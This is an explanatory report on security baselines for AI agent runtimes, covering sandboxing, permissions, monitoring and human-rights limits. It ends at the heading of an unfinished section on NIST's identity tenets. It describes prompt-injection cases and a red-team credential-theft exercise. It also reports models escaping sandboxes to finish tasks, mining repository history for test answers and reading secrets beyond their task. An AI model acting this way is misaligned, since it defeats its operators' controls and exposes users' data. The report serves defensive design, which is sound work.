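# Baseline security standards for the environments in which AI agents run

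## What an agent runtime is and what a baseline standard does

An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses actions and software carries them out through tools. The model only produces text. To delete a file or send an email, other software has to read that text, find the tool it names and run the tool with somebody's credentials. The runtime environment, or runtime, is where those actions execute. It consists of the software around the model, the processes that software starts, the files, the network, the credentials and the connected services. A control is a stated safeguard that someone can implement and assess, and a baseline is the minimum set of controls expected of every system in a defined class. A baseline security standard for agent runtimes would state the minimum controls that anyone who runs an agent has to put around it.

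By December 2026, no baseline security standard for agent runtimes had general acceptance. Companies, security agencies and volunteer groups had published advice and drafts, and a few laws covered parts of the subject. The clearest agreement is on least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) reviewed practice in several countries for the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors. They call least privilege a baseline requirement but say that no enforceable regulation yet mandates it. A newer, less settled idea is that the runtime could also enforce human-rights obligations, such as limits on what an agent may do with personal data.

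### The path of a tool call

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces one request through an agent like OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's machine and connects to files, mail and calendars. The user asks the agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet.

The message arrives at a gateway, which checks whether the sender is allowed to talk to the agent. The runtime then assembles a prompt from the agent's standing instructions, its stored memory, the session history, the descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model receives this prompt as one list of messages and returns a structured reply containing the name of a tool (a weather lookup, say) and its arguments (a town and seven dates). This reply is only a proposal, and nothing outside the model has changed yet.

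The harness, the software that passes information to the model and executes the tool calls it proposes, parses the reply. Many harnesses then send the tool call in a common format. In the Model Context Protocol, an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic created for connecting models to tools and data, the harness side sends a `tools/call` request to a server offering the tool. The draft of the protocol lets a server show callers different lists of tools, depending on what their credentials allow. The server can therefore limit an agent before the model proposes anything, for example by leaving a tool for sending money off the weather agent's list.

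The next step is the permission check. A permission lets an identified agent perform a given operation on a given resource under stated conditions, such as writing spreadsheets in one folder during this task. The check can be done by a person clicking "allow" or by a policy engine, which is software outside the model that allows, blocks or escalates a proposed action by fixed rules. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three settings that users of Anthropic's apps can choose for each action: always allow, ask first, or block. A user can let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval for each invitation it sends.

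Where a rule is enforced matters as much as what it permits. If "write only in this folder" is a sentence in the prompt, it holds only as long as the model follows it, and text that enters the prompt later can override it. Code that the model's output cannot alter enforces the rule even when the model has been manipulated. Pirch and colleagues studied four widely used agents and found that all four controlled file access at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that code also gets past the file access controls.

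Once the check passes, the tool runs. In a careful design, it runs inside a sandbox, an enforced boundary that limits what code run by the agent can read, change or reach. Ordinary operating systems already provide most of what is needed to build one. Egress control limits which outside addresses and services the runtime may contact, so the lookup can reach the forecasting service and nothing else. If the service requires a secret key, the key is safest outside the sandbox, in a component that adds it to the outgoing request, because code inside the sandbox cannot leak a key it doesn't have.

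When the forecast comes back, the harness appends it to the message list. The model reads the longer list and proposes the next call, which writes the spreadsheet. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the loop reaches a maximum number of steps. A log that the agent cannot edit should record each proposal, the decision on it, the arguments, the result and the authority under which the agent acted. Logging is often the weakest part of this process. Pirch and colleagues rated system logging as absent in three of their four agents and partial in the fourth.

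The terms for these parts are not settled, which matters to anyone drafting a standard. Anthropic uses "harness" for the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates. Pirch and colleagues use "agent runtime" for the mediating software alone. They compare this software to an operating system's kernel and the model to an untrusted user. A rule written for the runtime in that narrow sense could leave out the mail account and cloud storage connected to it, where much of the damage would happen.

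### Isolate, permit, monitor, stop

The controls along this path do four jobs. Isolation limits what the agent's code can access, regardless of what the code does. Permissions determine which operations the agent may perform within those limits for a particular task. Monitoring records and examines the agent's actions. Stopping halts the agent once something goes wrong and, where possible, undoes the effects of its actions.

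Bengio and colleagues spread these jobs over several of their ten principles and give fairly specific advice on each. Isolation has to cover files and network together, since a compromised agent can use whichever is open to get around restrictions on the other. Permissions should attach to the current task rather than the agent's lasting identity, so that access granted for one task ends with it. Monitoring has to run independently of the agent and cannot rely on its reports. The means of stopping the agent must sit outside its reasoning loop and should range from slowing its calls, through pausing and isolating it, to ending the process. Whoever controls the execution environment also has to reverse the agent's effects where necessary, because halting an agent does not restore files it has already deleted.

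Strength in one of a runtime's jobs does not make up for weakness in another. Suppose a company lets an agent summarise a folder of contracts and upload the summary to a cloud storage service. One contract contains hidden text with the access key to somebody else's account at the same service and an instruction to upload the whole folder there. The agent follows the instruction, and the contracts end up in that account. The sandbox worked, since the agent read nothing outside its folder. The egress control also worked, because the service is on the approved list. The log shows a successful, authorised upload. A narrower permission that allowed uploads only with the company's own key would have prevented the leak. A monitor that inspects each request before it leaves and can trigger a stop might also have prevented it.

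Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar case in one of the company's own products. Its engineers now treat adding an address to the approved list as granting access to every function reachable there. The paper also reports that the jobs can conflict, since the virtual machine that confined the agent also kept out customers' security monitoring software. Human approval is no substitute for a boundary, since Anthropic's users clicked "allow" on nearly every request.

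### Prompt injection, and harm without an attacker

The hidden text in the contract is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of an email in a user's inbox that tells the agent to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. The attack works because the user's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of the email all reach the model in a single list of messages. Nothing in the list itself enforces the difference between data and instructions, so how the model treats a passage depends on its training. In operating-system terms, all four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied put trusted and untrusted material into the same memory.

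The injected text can arrive in a web page, a file in a code repository, the output of an uncompromised tool, or a prompt that a user pastes in at a stranger's suggestion. If the agent saves a summary of what it has read to its long-term memory, the instruction may come back in every later session. The result is often a version of an old security failure called the confused deputy, in which an outsider gets a component to use its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf.

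Training has made models much harder to fool, though not immune. Anthropic's engineers report that on one benchmark of such attacks, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and that the rate rose to around 5–6% when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. These are a developer's figures for its own model, but the pattern matters for a standard because repeated attempts can defeat a defence that rarely fails. Pirch and colleagues go further and treat the model as wholly untrusted, because they think full resistance looks out of reach for the foreseeable future. Readers who don't share that forecast can still accept the resulting design rule that a runtime's limits should hold even when the model has been fooled.

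The same rule covers a problem that involves no attacker. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public for advice on agent security through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its announcement, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, separates the risks from hostile data, from models tampered with in training, and from models that take harmful actions "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". It includes specification gaming in the last group, where a system meets the letter of its goal in a way its designers did not want.

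Some of these cases are misunderstandings, as when a user asks an agent to free disk space and it deletes the only backup. Others result from the model's competence. Anthropic's engineers have seen their models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a code repository's history for the answers to a coding test. They argue that better models misread situations less often but also find more ways around restrictions, including ways nobody thought to block. A filter that searches incoming text for malicious instructions doesn't help in these cases, because they involve no such instructions. A limit on what the agent can affect works the same way whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or the model's own shortcut. This is the main argument for putting the baseline in the runtime, whichever model runs there.

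### What turns advice into a standard

A baseline standard has to state its requirements precisely enough that companies can't interpret them in very different ways. "Agents should be sandboxed" is sound advice, but it is nearly useless as a requirement, because one company could claim to follow it by running its agent in a locked virtual machine and another by switching on a setting that confines a single tool.

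A baseline standard first states which systems it covers and whom it binds. Specifying whom it binds is awkward for agents because several parties share the work, and a requirement that names only "agents" binds none of them. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of large AI developers, distinguishes the firms that deploy agents, the firms that supply tools and harnesses, and the outside services that agents visit.

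The drafting rules of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. Internet specifications write MUST and SHOULD in capitals, and SHOULD means that an implementer may depart from the text for a good reason after weighing the consequences. In the Model Context Protocol (2025), servers that offer tools MUST declare that they do so, but the provision that a human be able to refuse a tool call is only a SHOULD. The July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), keeps the refusal provision as a SHOULD. A vendor can therefore still claim that a product follows the protocol if it runs every tool call without asking anyone.

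A requirement also has to be assessable, so that two competent assessors would reach the same answer about the same system. The text has to indicate what evidence counts, such as configuration files, test results or logs. Conformance means meeting the requirements as shown by a defined assessment. The supplier, a customer or an independent certification body may carry out that assessment, and a claim of conformance can be much more or less trustworthy depending on which of them did.

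The vague sentence about sandboxing might then become the following:

> The deployer shall run every process that the agent starts, directly or through another process, in an environment that (a) blocks writes outside the task's working folder, (b) blocks reads of stored credentials, and (c) blocks network connections to any destination that the deployer did not approve before the task began. Software outside the agent's control shall enforce these limits and record each blocked attempt in a log that the agent cannot alter. To test this, the assessor runs a script inside the environment, with the agent's privileges, that tries to write to the user's home folder, read a planted password, contact an unapproved server by name and by numerical address, and change the sandbox's settings. The script then repeats each attempt from a child process. The system passes if every attempt fails and appears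 in the log.

The test uses a script rather than a model. A model might not attempt the forbidden write, and the assessor would then not learn whether the boundary blocks it. A script also gives the same result each time, which a model may not.

The rewritten requirement still has gaps. Pirch and colleagues point out that a sandbox protects only if all the relevant effects pass through it, and some tools run outside it by design, such as a database connector on the host machine. The scope clause would have to list those tools and set separate rules for them. The test also would not have protected the contracts in the earlier example, because the storage service was an approved destination. A baseline needs a separate requirement for what an agent may do at the addresses it is allowed to reach. The more exactly a requirement describes a mechanism, the sooner it will exclude a better one, so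 drafters often state the outcome as the requirement and give mechanisms only as examples.

Texts about agent security come in several kinds, and they differ in what happens to someone who ignores them.

| Kind of text | Who writes it | What happens if one ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Agencies, companies, industry groups | Nothing directly, though a customer or a court may later ask why |
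| Control catalogue | Usually a government agency or security body | Nothing, until a policy, contract or law selects controls from it |
| Formal standard | A recognised standards body, through a set procedure of drafts, comments and votes | No certificate or claim of conformance; possibly a breach of contract |
| Harmonised standard | A European standards body, at the European Commission's request | The firm has to show by other means that it complies with the law |
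| Law | A legislature, or an authority acting under its powers | Orders, fines or liability |

Guidance is the largest group. It includes the Frontier Model Forum's brief and will include any voluntary guidelines that result from NIST's request for advice. A control catalogue lists controls from which an organisation selects those that fit its systems. The best-known one, NIST's Special Publication 800-53, has hundreds of controls for information systems of every kind. ISO/IEC 42001 is a formal standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and firms can be certified against it. A harmonised standard is a European standard. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited it, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law it covers. The law itself is usually written in broader terms. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically over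 their lifetime, and Article 14 requires that people can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. Neither article specifies a log format or how fast the stop must act.

Summaries blur these categories, usually by making a document sound more binding than it is. Bengio and colleagues describe Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI as "mandating" assurance after deployment, but the framework is voluntary. The Model Context Protocol states many requirements as "MUST", but no regulator enforces them. Names can also mislead. US federal documents written since 29 September 2026 use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" because an executive order that day replaced the words "artificial intelligence" in official writing. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, kept the existing legal definition, so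 the new term implies no level of capability.

### The human-rights side

Human-rights law is binding, but on states first. A country that ratifies a treaty such as the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights takes on duties that lawyers usually sort into respecting rights in its own conduct, protecting people from abuses by others, including companies, and fulfilling rights through laws and institutions. The duty to respect rights applies to a police force that runs an agent over case files, while the duty to protect means the state must regulate a retailer whose agent reads customers' messages.

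For the retailer itself, the main reference is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They give companies a responsibility to respect human rights, whether or not the local government meets its own duties. A company should avoid causing or contributing to harm, and should try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to its products through its business partners. It does this through due diligence, which means assessing its effects on people's rights, acting on the findings, tracking the results and reporting on them. Where it has caused or contributed to harm, it should help remedy it. The Principles create no new obligations in international law, although some countries have since written parts of the method into statute, as France did in 2017. They are closer to voluntary guidance than to a formal standard, and they have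 no pass-or-fail test like the one above.

They do fit the way agents are built, where one firm makes the model, a second makes the harness and a third deploys the agent. If a harness records the full text of every document by default, its maker may be contributing to a harm that happens on a customer's premises, and it cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the customer.

Most rights can be limited, though a few, such as freedom from torture, are absolute. A limit must pass a four-part test. First, it must be legal, which means a public and reasonably precise law authorises it. Second, it must serve a legitimate aim, such as public safety or the rights of others. Third, it must be necessary, so it fails if a less intrusive measure would achieve the same aim. Fourth, it must be proportionate, so that the harm to the person does not outweigh the gain. The Covenant sets out much of this test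 for freedom of expression. UN bodies apply much the same test to privacy, although the treaty itself refers only to "arbitrary or unlawful" interference. The test is meant for states, and companies that adopt it use it as a method for their own due diligence.

A security baseline can itself limit rights, most obviously through monitoring. Suppose a public hospital runs an agent that sorts referral letters, and its runtime keeps a full copy of every letter indefinitely so that staff can investigate incidents. The aim is legitimate, and a statute may well authorise record-keeping, but it is harder to show that keeping every letter is necessary. Investigators could get most of what they need from a log of which file the agent opened, when, under whose authority and what it did next. The runtime could then keep full text only for the calls that a monitor flags. If that is enough, the complete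 archive fails the necessity test, however well the hospital secures it.

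## Isolating a coding agent on a developer's machine

A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in an online shop's software. The agent reads the repository, which contains the project's source code and its history, installs the third-party packages the project depends on, and runs the tests. Then it edits a file and runs the tests again. Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Sandlock* that one task can start dozens of commands a minute. Nobody has reviewed most of the code those commands run, and the same machine holds the developer's other projects and the keys to company servers.

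By default, a coding agent's commands run under the developer's own account, with all of the developer's permissions. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, ran a small agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 through four risky situations, ten times each. When the agent's environment variables held secrets, it went beyond its task and accessed them in all ten runs. It followed instructions planted in repository files in nine of ten runs. With no attacker involved, it used the command line in four of ten runs for a job that needed only its file tools. None of these failures required a software flaw, though forty runs with one older model can't give reliable rates.

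*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, explains why it isn't enough for the harness to check each command before running it. The harness can inspect a command and its arguments, but it can't control what another program does once the command has started it. An approved test runner, for example, can start any program. Limits in the operating system cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

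### What each layer shares with the host

A program gets files, memory and network connections through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Isolation layers differ mainly in which kernel handles the agent's system calls, and so in what a flaw in that kernel would expose.

Linux namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the machine, with its own file tree, process list and network. A process can't open a file that doesn't appear in its tree. Control groups, or cgroups, cap the memory, processor time and number of processes that the group can use. A Docker-style container is mostly a packaged file system whose programs run under namespaces and cgroups. The container shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in any kernel function that its code can call may let an attacker gain control of the machine, including every file that the namespaces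 hid.

*Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a working setup in which containers run without special privileges, have a read-only file system and are limited to 200 processes. The paper still treats them as a weaker boundary than a virtual machine, and the setup uses them only for jobs that need the graphics card, which is awkward to pass into a virtual machine.

Seccomp limits which system calls a program can make. A filter loaded before the agent's code starts checks each call's number and argument values. It can't decide by file name, because the argument is only the memory address where the name is stored. Blocking a rarely used call prevents the agent from exploiting a flaw in it, but the host's kernel still handles every call the filter allows, so a flaw in the code that opens files stays exposed.

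Landlock supplies the missing file rules by letting an ordinary program, without administrator rights, give up access to all files except those under named folders. Every process the program starts inherits these rules and cannot lift them. Landlock can also restrict TCP connections by port. But it runs inside the host's kernel, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can bypass it. The documentation for gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, describes the same weakness in namespaces, seccomp and Landlock when used on their own, because a single shared kernel enforces all of them and the confined program can still make calls to that kernel.

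gVisor places a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the agent and the host. This program, the Sentry, handles memory, signals and system calls itself. gVisor doesn't pass the agent's calls through to the host, although the Sentry makes some host calls of its own. A flaw in the host kernel's version of a call is therefore mostly out of reach, because the agent's code never runs that version. Someone who takes over the Sentry still faces seccomp and namespaces, which is why gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* calls the system a two-layer sandbox. Only a host flaw within reach of the Sentry's own calls would then expose the machine. Wang and Zheng object that the extra kernel slows build tools down and breaks some that depend on the finer details of Linux. Anthropic uses gVisor on its own servers for code that its claude.ai chat service runs, where files last for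 one session.

WebAssembly puts the boundary inside a program. Developers compile code to a portable instruction format, and a runtime executes it in a separate block of memory. The code can't make system calls and can call only the functions the runtime provides, so it can reach a kernel flaw only through one of those functions. But the code shares a process with the runtime, so an attacker who exploited a flaw in the runtime would gain that process's access to the host. WebAssembly suits small tools written for it but is a poor fit for the bug-fixing task, because the project's packages, compilers and tests would all have to work in the new format. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) lists 21 other sandboxes for agents, and only one, Capsule, relies on WebAssembly.

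A microVM is a virtual machine reduced to the few parts it needs to start quickly. It boots its own kernel on simulated hardware, and this guest kernel handles the agent's system calls. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the guest kernel gains control of the guest, including its files and network access. To reach the host, the attacker needs another flaw, either in the host program that simulates the hardware or in the host kernel's support for virtual machines. The guest and the host still share the physical processor and memory, along with any folder the user mounts in the guest. Amazon's Lambda service runs customers' code in microVMs.

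All six arrangements give the agent access to the workspace, the project folder it has to edit, so a stronger kernel boundary doesn't stop it from deleting the source code. Someone still has to decide which files and network addresses the task needs, whichever isolation layer is used.

### The NVIDIA Red Team's rules

NVIDIA's guidance covers that decision for coding agents. Based on the attacks it has seen, NVIDIA calls three controls mandatory and recommends six more. The guidance is not binding, so even the "mandatory" controls are advice.

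| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known-good addresses | Mandatory | Stops an attacker from taking data out or controlling the machine remotely |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Some files elsewhere, such as shell start-up scripts, run automatically later, outside the sandbox |
| Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | Hooks and tool-server settings can start commands outside the sandbox |
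| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Makes it harder to find secrets and explore the machine |
| Sandbox the whole code editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Otherwise its extensions and tool servers run unconfined |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Puts the host's kernel out of direct reach |
| Ask the user again for every exception | Recommended | One approval should not cover later actions that nobody has seen |
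| Inject secrets from outside when needed | Recommended | Keeps keys out of the agent's environment |
| Clear or replace the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Old code and secrets otherwise pile up |

A hook is a command that the agent's software runs automatically at a set moment, such as whenever the user submits a prompt. Because configuration files can define hooks, the rule on these files also applies inside the workspace, where the agent can otherwise write freely. NVIDIA does not allow the agent to ask for approval to change these files, so the developer has to make any changes by hand.

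NVIDIA recommends a network proxy with a short list of approved addresses. It also recommends limiting DNS lookups to trusted servers, because a lookup can itself carry data out. A company should be able to block some destinations outright, so that an employee can't approve them in a hurry.

The weak point in this ranking is file reads. NVIDIA recommends but does not require blocking reads outside the workspace, and the operating-system sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has also allowed reads by default. When reads are allowed, only the network rule protects a stored key. In a February 2026 exercise by Anthropic's red team, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a step that sent cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Training and filters did little because the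 instruction came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and the network work in such a case. A baseline should therefore block the agent from reading at least the folders that hold credentials.

The rule on configuration files also has a gap, because it covers only what the agent writes, and a repository can already contain hostile settings when it arrives. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code acted on material from a new project before the user had said whether to trust it. Anthropic fixed this by postponing reading a project's settings until after the user has answered. A standard would need a similar rule about the order of events at start-up, because a sandbox can't protect against anything that runs before it starts.

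### A policy for the bug fix

NVIDIA suggests sorting permissions into four tiers: things nobody can approve, free use of the workspace, named exceptions, and a default refusal that the user can lift case by case. For the online shop, the policy might look like this, in no particular product's syntax:

```
TASK     fix the failing date test in ~/shop
EXPIRES  when the task ends, or after two hours

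NEVER (no approval possible)
  write    shell start-up files, ~/.gitconfig, system folders
  write    settings, hooks and tool-server lists, also in ~/shop
  read     ~/.ssh, ~/.aws, browser profiles

ALLOW IN THE WORKSPACE
  read, write    ~/shop and a private temporary folder

ALLOW BY NAME
  read       language tools and system libraries
  connect    pypi.org, files.pythonhosted.org (through the proxy)

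ASK EACH TIME
  everything else

SECRETS    none inside the sandbox
LIMITS     200 processes, 4 GB of memory
LOG        every refusal and approval, outside the sandbox
```

The harness starts both the agent's command line and its file editor under this policy. The two approved addresses belong to the public registry of Python packages, but the policy leaves out the registry's separate upload address. Anyone can open an account on the registry, so an agent that could reach the upload address could publish the shop's code.

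The model then proposes to install the project's packages. The harness creates a process, applies the file rules and the system-call filter to it, and only then starts the installer inside it. The sandbox has no network connection of its own, only a channel to the proxy outside. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code on Linux describes this arrangement, in which a tool called bubblewrap isolates the files and a small relay program carries traffic to the proxy. When the installer requests `pypi.org`, the proxy finds the name on its list, opens the connection and passes the packages back. The kernel lets the installer write them to a subfolder of `~/shop` because that subfolder is in the workspace. Any set-up script that a package runs inherits the same limits.

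The agent then runs the tests. One of the new packages contains a script that tries to add a hook to the agent's settings in `~/shop`. Landlock alone could not easily stop it, because a Landlock rule grants access to a folder and everything in it, and can't exclude a subfolder. So the harness has used a namespace to mount the settings folder read-only, and has put an empty read-only folder wherever a settings folder did not yet exist. The kernel blocks the write with a "read-only file system" error, which appears in the test output that the model reads next. If the model proposes the same edit through the file editor, that fails too, and the harness doesn't show the developer an approval prompt.

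The policy also requires a log entry, but Linux doesn't normally record a failed write to a read-only folder. A product that blocks every such write can therefore still fail the logging requirement, unless the developer turns on system-call auditing or runs a supervising process that detects the attempts.

The shop's task needs no secrets, but many tasks do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the web version of Claude Code sends its changes to the code-hosting site GitHub through a proxy. The sandbox holds only a limited credential for the proxy. The proxy checks that the agent is pushing to the branch configured for the task, then attaches the real token outside the sandbox. The agent can therefore deliver its work but can't use the developer's account for anything else.

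### Sandlock: rules in the kernel, decisions outside it

Sandlock is an open-source Linux sandbox that needs no administrator rights, container image or cgroups. It divides its rules by when the information needed to apply them becomes available. The folders the agent may write to are known before a command starts, so Sandlock turns this list into Landlock and seccomp rules that the kernel applies. When a program tries to reach an address, Sandlock learns the address only at that moment, so seccomp pauses the program and hands the request to a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox.

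Sandlock's supervisor copies the requested address once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself from that copy. If it instead approved the address and let the program's call continue, another thread of the program could change the address in memory before the kernel read it. When the supervisor can't decide safely, it refuses the connection. It also looks up each approved host name only once, at the start, so an attacker can't later point an approved name to a different machine.

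The software that launches the sandbox can also tighten permissions during a task. For example, installing packages requires the network but running the shop's tests does not, so the software can cut off the network for the rest of the run when it detects that the test runner has started. Wang and Zheng warn against treating a command's name as the boundary, because hostile code can rename a program. The software uses the name only to decide when to tighten the rules that the kernel enforces. Sandlock can also keep all file changes in a separate layer until the command ends, so the user can preview them before accepting or discarding them.

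The preliminary measurements are good. On a six-core workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and a trivial command took about 44 times as long under Docker. The database Redis ran at its normal speed under Sandlock and at about 76% of it under Docker. For network messages that go through the supervisor, a round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is still trivial next to a call to a model, which takes at least a tenth of a second. Python, Node, make and the test runner pytest worked unmodified once the policy allowed access to their temporary folders. Wang and Zheng leave a systematic study of compatibility to later work.

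The start-up comparison assumes a new container for every command. If an agent keeps one container open for the whole task, most of the start-up delay occurs only once, but the installer and the tests then usually run with the same permissions. The stronger argument for a fast sandbox is that each command can have its own policy.

There is much less evidence on security. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a file outside the policy or contacting an unapproved host. All ten came out as intended, but none was an attack on the sandbox itself. They exclude kernel flaws from the threats Sandlock addresses and say that a microVM remains the right choice where hostile parties share a machine. Because Sandlock does not use cgroups, its supervisor counts the memory that programs request, which catches a buggy program but can miss one designed to exhaust the machine. Sandlock needs Linux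 6.12 or later and will not start on an older kernel rather than run with weaker rules.

### SideKernel: a microVM that people might use

Prasakis began SideKernel, a practicum project at Georgia Tech, by asking why developers don't use existing sandboxes. He surveyed 80 people online, 68 of whom used coding agents. Among the agent users, 26 (38%) ran their agents in a sandbox, seven had stopped, and 35 (51%) never had. Most of those 35 had never considered it, and nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort.

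Prasakis treats the figures as anecdotal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so he expects sandbox use to be lower among developers in general. But the survey may undercount it, because seven of the 35 said that their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. If those seven had it switched on, the share of respondents who confined their agents rises to 33 of 68, which still leaves about half who did not.

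Of the 33 people who had used a sandbox, eight complained of having to set up their tools and logins again, eight of trouble with networking, and seven of difficulty sharing files. SideKernel is meant to remove these obstacles on Apple computers. It starts a fresh microVM with its own Linux kernel and mounts the developer's current folder in it. Saved changes to the environment persist between sessions. A proxy on the host adds the credentials for Claude to outgoing requests, so the credentials stay outside the microVM, except briefly if the user first logs in there. The agent can request a file from elsewhere on the computer, and the developer approves the request outside the sandbox.

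SideKernel gives up some controls for convenience. It can cut off all traffic except to Anthropic's servers, but it has no list of approved addresses. To install the shop's packages, the developer has to allow access to the whole Internet, which breaks the first rule in NVIDIA's guidance. SideKernel also keeps no log of what the agent does or which outside addresses it contacts. When a program in the guest opens a network port, SideKernel automatically makes it available on the host. Prasakis accepts that a malicious agent could use this to expose a harmful service there.

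In a comparison of 23 features drawn from the survey, SideKernel and the commercial Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the three other working products passed 12. SideKernel's developer acknowledges that he chose and ran the tests himself. They check whether a feature exists and provide little evidence about speed or resistance to attack. SideKernel has had no formal security review, and it can't test native Mac applications because its guest runs Linux. In principle, its separate kernel is a stronger boundary than Sandlock's shared one, but for this bug fix, Sandlock's network rules would better protect the shop's code from theft.

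### Approval fatigue and the cost to usefulness

Without a sandbox, the usual safeguard is to ask the developer before each risky action. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment in the same post, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study and put a clearly dangerous command in one approval prompt per session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

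The vendor published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than people are with their own code. However, the 13.6% figure would need a very large correction before the prompts could be considered a dependable safeguard. Users also weaken the prompts by approving some commands in advance. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that does this, and many of those rules covered an entire programming language, which comes close to approving everything.

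Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, uses a second model as a classifier to judge each action. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. In a separate test, it missed 7% of attacks designed to beat it, even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A classifier can catch harmful actions that a sandbox would permit, such as deleting files in the workspace, but it will miss some that a fixed boundary would always stop.

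NVIDIA treats approvals as an occasional fallback and calls for a new approval for each exception. This works only if the policy allows enough ordinary work in advance to keep exceptions rare. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox in which it could work freely, approval prompts in its internal use fell by 84%.

Sandboxes still take time to maintain, and they restrict what the agent can do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. The shop's developer will run into this the first time a test needs a database on the host or a package from a private server. If configuring the sandbox takes longer than fixing the bug, the developer will be tempted to turn it off.

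Anthropic faced a similar choice with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The first design ran the entire agent inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's control loop to the host and kept only code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved locally installed tool servers to the host, partly because some of them had to work with databases there. Anthropic believes that moving the loop had minimal effect on security, since the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. The tool servers, however, now run like any other software on the user's computer, and Anthropic leaves it to administrators to decide which ones to enable.

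### Trusted software outside the boundary

A sandboxed agent is useful only if something leaves the sandbox. In the bug fix, that is the edited source code. The developer's editor, version-control program and build tools all read it. These programs run outside the sandbox with the developer's full rights, and some of them act automatically on what they find in a project folder. If the agent's output can determine what one of them does, that program becomes a confused deputy, and the agent can cause effects that its own permissions forbid, even if the sandbox enforces every rule.

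Ziv Karliner, chief executive of the security firm Pillar Security, writes in a column for SC Media that his researchers presented seven case studies of popular coding tools in 2026. In each, a confined agent interacted with trusted software outside its sandbox and the intended boundary failed. Karliner concludes that the security boundary has to include every system that receives, trusts or acts on the agent's output. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the conclusion follows from the way these tools work.

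The software that acts on an agent's output may be on another machine. Many teams use a build pipeline, a service that automatically tests new code, often publishes it, and holds the passwords needed to do so. Goel points out that an agent in a well-made container may still be able to start such a pipeline and, through it, do things the container doesn't allow. In his experiment, pipeline scripts leaked secrets in all ten runs that had no safeguard. He proposes checking scripts against a policy before the pipeline runs them.

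A stronger isolation layer doesn't solve this problem, because a microVM delivers the same edited files to the editor as a container does. Running the editor and its extensions in the sandbox too, as NVIDIA recommends, leaves fewer trusted programs outside, but the code has to come out eventually. *Steerability via constraints* has the user fetch the agent's work by hand at that point and decide branch by branch what to accept. This review is less prone to fatigue than approving individual commands, because it happens once per piece of work. Anthropic's figures offer some support, since users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users can still miss things during review, and tools outside the sandbox should not run anything from the folder until the review is complete.

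A product could pass a scripted test of its isolation boundary even if an editor on the host acts on whatever the agent writes. An assessor applying a standard therefore also needs a list of every program that reads the agent's output, showing what each one does without user approval and whose credentials it uses.

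## NIST's tenets for agent identity and authorization

A sandbox limits what an agent can do on one machine. When the agent books a flight or edits a customer record, the effect happens on someone else's server, which must accept or reject the request. To do this well, the server needs to identify which software sent the request, on whose behalf and with what authority. Many agents make this impossible by logging in with their user's own password, so their requests look like the user's.

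NIST has worked on agent identity and authorization since early 2026 through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten voluntary design tenets for systems that manage agents' identities. It has yet to publish the instructions for following them.

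### From a concept paper to ten tenets

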